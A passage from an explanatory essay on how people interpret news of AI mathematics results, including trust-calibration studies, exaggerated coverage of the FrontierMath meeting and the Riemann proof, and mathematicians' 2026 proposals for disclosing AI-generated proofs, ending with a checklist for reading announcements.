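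Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model that is probably right, but worst for a user who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers concluded that larger models can create false confidence. But the difference was small. The score for the cautious user, which is roughly the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, was 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. People would therefore have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. All eight models are also several generations old.

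### Judging AI by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI, which they call human projection. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The average adult answered 67% correctly, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82%. ChatGPT did about as well on the questions people found hard as on the ones they found easy.

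A group of 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success on a sample of these questions, and another 222 predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. For each percentage point of difficulty, the predictions fell by about 0.65 points for the person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. So people expected questions that are harder for humans to be harder for ChatGPT too, but the effect was only about half as strong as it was for a person.

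Participants predicted on average that ChatGPT would score 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they overestimated it on the easiest questions, predicting about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, predicting 65%, when it scored around 80% on both. The question of whether the public overestimates AI may therefore not have a single answer.

Dreyfuss and Raux also showed people one result and measured how their predictions changed. A success on a hard question raised expectations more than a success on an easy one, by an estimated difference of roughly 13 percentage points. But they measured this only for predictions about other hard questions, because people already expected the AI to get nearly all the easy ones right.

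In a third experiment, people chose between human and AI workers for two sets of problems. The AI got 66% right on both, while humans got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set. The best policy was therefore to use AI only for the hard problems. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants still gave both sets to the AI when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, while 15% did so when the experimenters presented the same AI as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The mistake also made a fairly small difference to the results. With ten problems of each kind, using AI for everything would give about 13 correct answers on average instead of 14.

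A more recent study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on how much projection affects behaviour. It showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams and made mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who saw one error in ten attempts bid 27 cents on average, and those who saw five bid 21 cents. If participants projected human difficulty onto the tool, errors on simple diagrams should have lowered their bids more than errors on complex ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

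The two studies can be partly reconciled. Anthis and colleagues found that easy errors lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than hard errors did, though the bids barely differed. Projection may therefore affect what people say about AI more than what they do with it. Exploratory results also suggested that easy errors might matter more to people who rarely follow AI news.

### From an Olympiad problem to a list of appointments

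Suppose a woman reads that an AI model has solved an Olympiad problem, and wonders whether to let it go through her family's emails and list every appointment. She thinks any given model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model would solve the Olympiad problem 50% of the time and get the list right 99% of the time. A weak model would solve the problem 1% of the time and get the list right 80% of the time.

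Before reading the news, the reader thinks the model is equally likely to be weak, producing a correct list 80% of the time, or strong, producing one 99% of the time. She therefore expects a correct list 89.5% of the time. After the news, she thinks the model is about 98% likely to be strong, since a weak one would almost never have solved the problem. She now expects a correct list 98.6% of the time, or one or two incorrect lists in 100 instead of ten or eleven.

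Her reasoning would be excellent if the model were a person, because someone who can solve Olympiad problems can nearly always copy dates carefully. But a machine's abilities can be much more uneven. If this model gets 90% of the lists right, she has gone from an accurate belief to a wrong one because of a true headline, whereas if it gets 98% right, her belief is now more accurate than it was.

Real people would probably revise their beliefs less than she does. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The assistant's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Within a task, people revised their beliefs about half as much as the laws of probability require. Their beliefs also carried over between tasks, even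 though the tasks were unrelated. For every ten points higher that people rated the assistant's accuracy at the end of the first task, they expected it to be three or four points more accurate at the start of the second.

That carry-over seems to conflict with the finding that most pairs of questions don't affect each other. The results may differ because people in the newer study had used one assistant repeatedly and formed an overall opinion of it, while people in the older study saw a single answer from an unnamed model. A headline is more like the single answer, though months of headlines about Claude may be more like using an assistant. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expected an AI's abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

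If 30 to 40% of a rise in expectations also carried over from headlines, a reader whose opinion of a model's mathematics rose by 20 points would expect it to do six to eight points better on appointments. Expectations for most easy tasks don't have that much room to rise. Before seeing ChatGPT solve anything, people in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right. Headlines about Olympiad medals may do little to create excessive trust in AI on easy tasks, because people already had that trust. But the headlines could still make people less likely to check its work.

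### The "secret" meeting of May 2025

In June 2025, Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reported on a weekend meeting in Berkeley where mathematicians wrote questions for the FrontierMath benchmark. It called the meeting a "clandestine mathematical conclave" and said the participants, thirty of the world's most renowned mathematicians, were stunned by OpenAI's model o4-mini. Ken Ono, one of the judges, said colleagues thought such models were "approaching mathematical genius". The article mentions that Ono was also a freelance consultant for Epoch AI, which ran the meeting.

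The headline got stronger as other outlets picked up the story. The original described researchers struggling to outsmart the AI. Live Science ran the story as *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, and BroBible as *Artificial Intelligence Beat 30 Of The World’s Best Mathematicians*, which made it sound like a match. Yet the group found ten questions that the model couldn't answer.

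Asok (2025) corrected the story in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, with help from five other mathematicians. Epoch AI had advertised the meeting on social media, so it was not very secret. The non-disclosure agreement that participants signed covered only the problems. The participants were a narrow group, mostly from California and already interested in AI.

The more important corrections were about what the model had done. Every question needed a definite answer that a computer could check, such as a large whole number, so the participants mostly didn't think of the questions as research problems. Sometimes the model got the right answer by solving a much simpler, related problem. Asok would have failed a student who did that. The model also could not draw and manipulate simple pictures of knots. The article had called the model much faster than a professional mathematician,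 and Asok pointed out that this is also true of a calculator.

The atmosphere affected the experts too. Stories of problems the model had solved passed from group to group, which Asok describes as "a kind of echo effect". The mathematician Yang Hui He gave a similar warning in Scientific American's article, saying that o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation" because it wrote so confidently that people might trust it too much.

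Asok's account is a better guide to what o4-mini could do in May 2025 than the excited articles, which exaggerated what had happened in Berkeley. But the articles gave their readers a better idea of what was coming. A year after the meeting, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so readers who had concluded from Asok's account that AI was still far from real research would have been wrong. Asok expected the models to keep improving and advised caution about predicting how good they would become at research.

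### The Riemann reports of November 2026

Early reports of the Riemann proof were mostly careful. Levent Alpöge wrote on Friday 20 November, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". Scientific American reported in its headline that day that an Anthropic mathematician "claims to prove" the hypothesis, and Yates subtitled his article "Huge news, if true". This caution was right until the organisations behind Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

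Headlines the following Monday erred in opposite directions. TechSpot wrote that the problem "may have fallen to AI", although the doubt had been settled two days earlier. Its readers might doubt that anyone had proved the hypothesis at all. Euronews's English headline was right that there was a proof, but it said AI had "just cracked" the problem and left out Alpöge, who had guided the work for weeks. Its readers would overestimate what Claude had done alone. The French edition more accurately credited Claude with helping to solve the problem.

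The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is about 60,000 pages long, not the 250,000 that Harrison Dupré and many others reported. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge, the source of the false figure, admitted on the Monday that it was a joke. At 20 pages a day, the proof would take about eight years to read, instead of 34. The correction doesn't affect the Lean proof.

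Some of the coverage also made claims about other abilities. Euronews wrote in its summary that some people wondered whether the proof was the beginning of "advanced super intelligence". Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, predicted more narrowly that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Yudkowsky at least names the feature that other tasks would need to share with mathematics. Neither inference follows from the proof alone, and a reader who sees only the word "superintelligence" cannot tell which other abilities researchers have tested.

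### Learning to ignore real advances

False claims can also lead people to dismiss true ones. Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) opened with a list of the site's earlier headlines on the subject, including a claimed proof in 2008 and its rebuttal by prominent mathematicians, and invited readers to add one more. Anyone who had ignored every proof of the hypothesis announced in the previous 167 years would have been right.

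AI companies have given people similar reasons for doubt. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive made a false claim about ten Erdős problems. Someone who ignored all the companies' announcements after that would have missed the first real solutions three months later. The forecasters on Metaculus, who expected the Riemann hypothesis to stay open until 2035, also underestimated AI.

The experiments suggest why distrust might spread, though none tested this with news. In Vafa and colleagues' data, failures changed beliefs more often than successes did. Biswas and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. In the same way, one company's false claim could make readers doubt another's true claim.

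Strange mistakes can put people off an AI more than understandable ones do. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting advice chatbot that is usually very helpful. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while an answer about baby food is bizarre. Of the parents who saw the more understandable kind of mistake, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind, although other parents had rated the two kinds equally useless. A widely shared screenshot of an AI failing at something trivial could similarly mislead people into thinking it can't do anything difficult.

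Projecting human difficulty onto AI can lead people first to underuse it and then to overuse it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theoretical model, people who do this adopt an improving AI too late, because its mistakes on easy tasks put them off. Once they adopt it, they use it for everything, including tasks that humans still do better.

### An experiment on mathematics headlines

A study could isolate the effect of mathematics headlines by randomly assigning adults to four groups. The first would read a short, true article about an AI system proving a famous conjecture. The second would read the same article with two added sentences about how much people had helped and how many other problems the system had failed to solve. The third would read an equally positive article about the same company opening an office. The fourth would read a false claim and its correction, then the true article.

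All participants would then predict how many times out of 100 the system would succeed at tasks such as proving a theorem, adding up a bill, listing appointments from emails and answering "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. The researchers would run the system on those tasks and pay participants for accurate predictions. They would ask separately how worried participants were, and repeat all the questions two weeks later to see whether any effect lasted.

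The groups' estimates must be compared with the system's real performance to tell whether the headline made them more or less accurate. Suppose the third group expects 80 correct bills and the first expects 90. The headline has changed people's beliefs, but if the true figure is 85, the average estimate is off by five in both groups. If the true figure is 95, the headline has made the average more accurate.

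Such a study would have to be fairly large, because reading one article probably has a small effect. If people's predictions have a standard deviation of 25 points, each of the four groups would need about 1,100 people, or 4,400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Vafa and colleagues collected more than four times that number of judgements, but each of their participants supplied 15.

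## Proposed rules for announcing results

Readers can draw sound conclusions from an announcement only if the company discloses enough about how it got the result. In 2025 the IMO's organisers asked AI companies to do little more than delay their announcements. During 2026 mathematicians asked for much more, including disclosure of the number of failures and the computing cost, and an end to some of the tests.

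### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 researchers, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met at Leiden University in the Netherlands to discuss how automation was changing mathematics. A working group of 16 then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which it released on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

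The working group objected to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper that experts could evaluate. In its view, such reports exaggerate the role of the software and understate the human work it builds on. It also objected to companies using mathematical tasks to measure the general reasoning ability of their products. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, said in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* that companies like to suggest that AGI is imminent and that a model that can solve mathematical problems can solve everything.

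The group told governments, under the heading "Don't believe the hype", that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It advised them to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reports. This is good advice for judging a particular result. In October 2025, a mathematician could have told a minister that GPT-5 had found published answers to ten Erdős problems rather than solving them itself. Experts are less reliable as forecasters. Several prominent mathematicians expected AI to take longer than it did to produce new ideas or prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a government that relied on their forecasts would have been badly surprised by November 2026.

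The working group asked companies that collaborate with mathematicians to follow the same standards it set for everyone. Papers should disclose the software and computing used, so that readers can see otherwise hidden help and expense. Authors should try to credit the sources of their ideas, so that old ideas don't pass for new ones. Results should go through peer review, and employees should be free to speak openly about company policies. Outsiders may have to wait a long time for details. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's Olympiad results in 2024, more than a year before a peer-reviewed journal published its methods (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*).

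Nobody in the working group asked companies to report failed attempts. A company could therefore comply with the whole declaration while announcing only its successes.

A disclosure rule also has to be specific. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. Of the 42 papers in his pile, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. The conference required authors to disclose their use of AI, but the policy was so vague that Kretschmer called it "effectively useless". One team admitted that they had never read their own paper and had submitted it to see whether AI-written work could get past the referees.

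### The Fields Medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medalists published a joint statement. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explains that the statement grew out of a week of discussions and that the signatories thought the matter too urgent to consult more widely.

The medallists wrote that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as benchmarks. They agreed with Tao that solving a famous problem used to produce ideas that others developed and taught. Companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. The medallists feared that mass-producing answers this way could leave fewer people to develop the ideas behind them.

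The medallists' complaint is mainly about how the benchmarks affect mathematics, and only partly about what the public learns from them. A company could publish every failure and every dollar spent and still do what the medallists object to. They called on the companies, mathematicians and society to address the problem urgently, but made no detailed requests.

Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September. Others thought it didn't hold mathematicians responsible enough. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that nobody should have expected corporations to share mathematicians' goals. Doğan argued that universities had spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produced, so it was strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at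 producing them. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agreed with the medallists about the companies but said that mathematicians had not put understanding first either. If these critics are right, mathematicians helped give solved problems the prestige that now makes them useful as advertisements for AI companies.

### The Advisory Group

In response to the statement, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. AGMAI is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, who had declined to sign the medallists' statement, and Martin Hairer, who had signed it.

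Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that the group's members are unpaid, that nobody else takes part in their discussions, and that they have signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. He admits that the companies can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity, and that nine people can't represent all mathematicians. But he thought it would be hard to complain about the companies' conduct after refusing to tell them how to improve it. In a reply to the post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that advice would help, since the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been interested.

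The group's first task was urgent because OpenAI had solutions to more than 100 open problems waiting for release. The group asked mathematicians how a company should release such results and got more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people chose whether to reply, so the survey doesn't establish what most mathematicians want.

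The recommendations rest on three principles. Companies should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. If nobody understands a result yet, the company must help pay for the work of understanding it. Mathematicians, not the companies, should direct that work.

The group first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Other people could then run the same model on the same problem to see how often it fails and how much guidance it needs. The group expected that companies might not comply, and wrote the rest of its advice for those that continue the practice.

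For a proof that a mathematician fully understands, the group recommends the usual practice of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. It makes more detailed requests about proofs that even the people who prompted the AI don't understand.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on the group's advice. The table compares the release with the main requests.

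| Request | Distortion it would reduce | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced problems off private models | Outsiders can't repeat the test | Missed |
| Release results as soon as possible | The public hears of proofs that nobody can check | Met |
| Cite related work and write readable papers | Old ideas look new, and new ones are hard to find | Partly met: OpenAI promised to improve both |
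| Use a repository that no AI company controls and that records changes | A company can alter or remove a result unnoticed | Partly met: rules for revisions, but in OpenAI's own repository |
| Give the model's name, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Human help and heavy computing stay hidden | Partly met: ten reasoning summaries and an average computing time, but no model name |
| Check proofs in Lean where possible, and state which are checked | Wrong proofs count as results | Partly met: complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems |
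| Say how the company chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Reporting bias | Partly met: a total of about 4,000 problems tried |
| Fund the work of understanding through outside nonprofits | A solved problem passes for an understood one | Promised, with few details |

The most useful disclosure was that OpenAI had tried 4,000 problems, because it had given no such number with its ten results in August. But the group had asked about failures on problems "of comparable difficulty", and a single total doesn't show how many failures were on problems as hard as the solved ones. The announcement also doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems.

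OpenAI was open about the unchecked proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Some of the shortcomings arose because the group had advised both speed and careful scholarship. Searching the literature had taken a lot of work even for Google DeepMind's 13 Erdős problems. Nobody could have done it for 372 problems in a week, though OpenAI could have started earlier.

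The group also urged companies not to use mathematical results as marketing. It is unclear whether OpenAI complied, because it presented the release as a service to mathematics but said in the same announcement that it was working to release the model.

OpenAI openly rejected the group's first request, to stop testing private models. It said it needed to keep evaluating them on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) accused the company of ignoring the "central premise" of the group's position and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. But the group had written most of its recommendations for companies that refused that request, and OpenAI followed at least part of nearly all of them.

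### Anthropic and Google

The Advisory Group addressed its recommendations to every company with powerful models. Anthropic's Riemann announcement in November met some of them. Anthropic released a Lean proof and an account of the human guidance, but not a readable paper, the computing cost or a model that outsiders could use. Outsiders know more about the human guidance behind this proof than behind most of OpenAI's October results, but less about the computing.

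In its study of Erdős problems, Google DeepMind reported its failures and looked for earlier solutions months before the group asked companies to do so.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, was much less sympathetic to the Fields Medallists. He wrote on Proofs and Prompts that their objections "will not age well". He was giving a personal view and not speaking for the company.

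### Objections to the requests

Nguyen mainly argues that a verified proof is useful whatever its origin. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't fully absorbed, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no one person may ever master. He thinks relying on machine-made proofs checked by computer extends this practice. People once worked hard to determine longitude at sea, and few people regret that satellites now do it.

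To judge a system that produced a proof, people need to know about its failures, its cost and the help it got from humans. This is so even though Nguyen is right that a theorem's truth doesn't depend on who or what proved it.

Other critics suspect that mathematicians are protecting their own position. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he fears for his job, and says that many recent statements confuse such fears with the purpose of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, thinks that the declaration's recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. This objection has some force against the request to keep private models off advanced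 problems, but little against the request to publish the number of failures, because that protects nobody's job.

Companies may also worry about trade secrets. Portegies told Sloman that people working on AI proofs often "retreat behind closed doors" because of the commercial interest. Most of the requested facts are not very sensitive. For example, the number of problems tried reveals almost nothing about how a company built its model. The model's full reasoning is more sensitive, because a competitor could train on it, but the Advisory Group asked only for a summary. An exact computing cost might help competitors estimate the size of an unreleased model. OpenAI avoided this by stating the average cost in hours of ChatGPT Pro, which outsiders could convert into a rough price.

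Some of the requests could delay useful results, though the group tried to limit this. If checking a proof in Lean would take too long, the group allows the company to publish the proof and say what remains unchecked. Keeping advanced problems off private models would delay results longer, until the model's release. Companies also have good reason to find out what a model can do before they release it, but they could learn much of this from problems like First Proof's, whose contributors already have unpublished proofs. A narrower rule might allow such tests and reserve open problems for models that everyone can use.

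Alonso's *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026) notes that the group also wants fair access to the technology, so that science does not split into a hierarchy. Releasing a model would not fully achieve this, because few universities could afford a search like the one OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes equations.

### The Harvard summit

On 22 and 23 October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. One of their five working groups dealt with collaboration between universities and AI laboratories. The Association for Human Mathematics had just called for a boycott of OpenAI, but Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with industry and government. It recommends that the mathematical community guide these partnerships and that they serve human understanding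 and AI safety as well as discovery. The participants also proposed flexible leave, joint appointments and internships so that staff and students could move more easily between universities and other employers.

Such partnerships would give more mathematicians a close view of how companies get their results. They could also leave fewer independent experts to judge those results. Ken Ono, for example, was a consultant for Epoch AI when he praised o4-mini. The Leiden working group's demand that employees be free to criticise company policies would become more important.

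The summit's participants partly answered Doğan's complaint about what universities reward. They said that departments had judged mathematicians mainly by their theorems for decades, and should now give less credit for the first proof of a result, particularly if AI tools can produce it with little work. They said more credit should go to people who pose good questions or turn a verified AI proof into something readable. If departments adopt this, a first proof may eventually become a less attractive advertisement, though the public will probably take longer than hiring committees to change its view.

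### A checklist for reading an announcement

Most announcements will leave some of these questions unanswered. A missing answer is a reason to be less confident about what the system will do next, though seldom a reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked.

- How many problems did the company try, and how did it choose them? Ten solutions from ten problems and ten from 500 can produce the same headline.
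- How many attempts did the system make at each problem, and who or what picked the successful one?
- What did the work cost, including the failed attempts?
- Did people suggest a method, pass on ideas or choose an easier version to start with, or did they only supply the problem statement?
- Has a specialist outside the company looked for earlier solutions, and had anyone tried hard to solve the problem before?
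- Who or what checked the proof? If it was Lean, has somebody who knows the subject confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one?
- Can outsiders use the same model, with the same harness and budget? If not, the product they can buy may do much worse.
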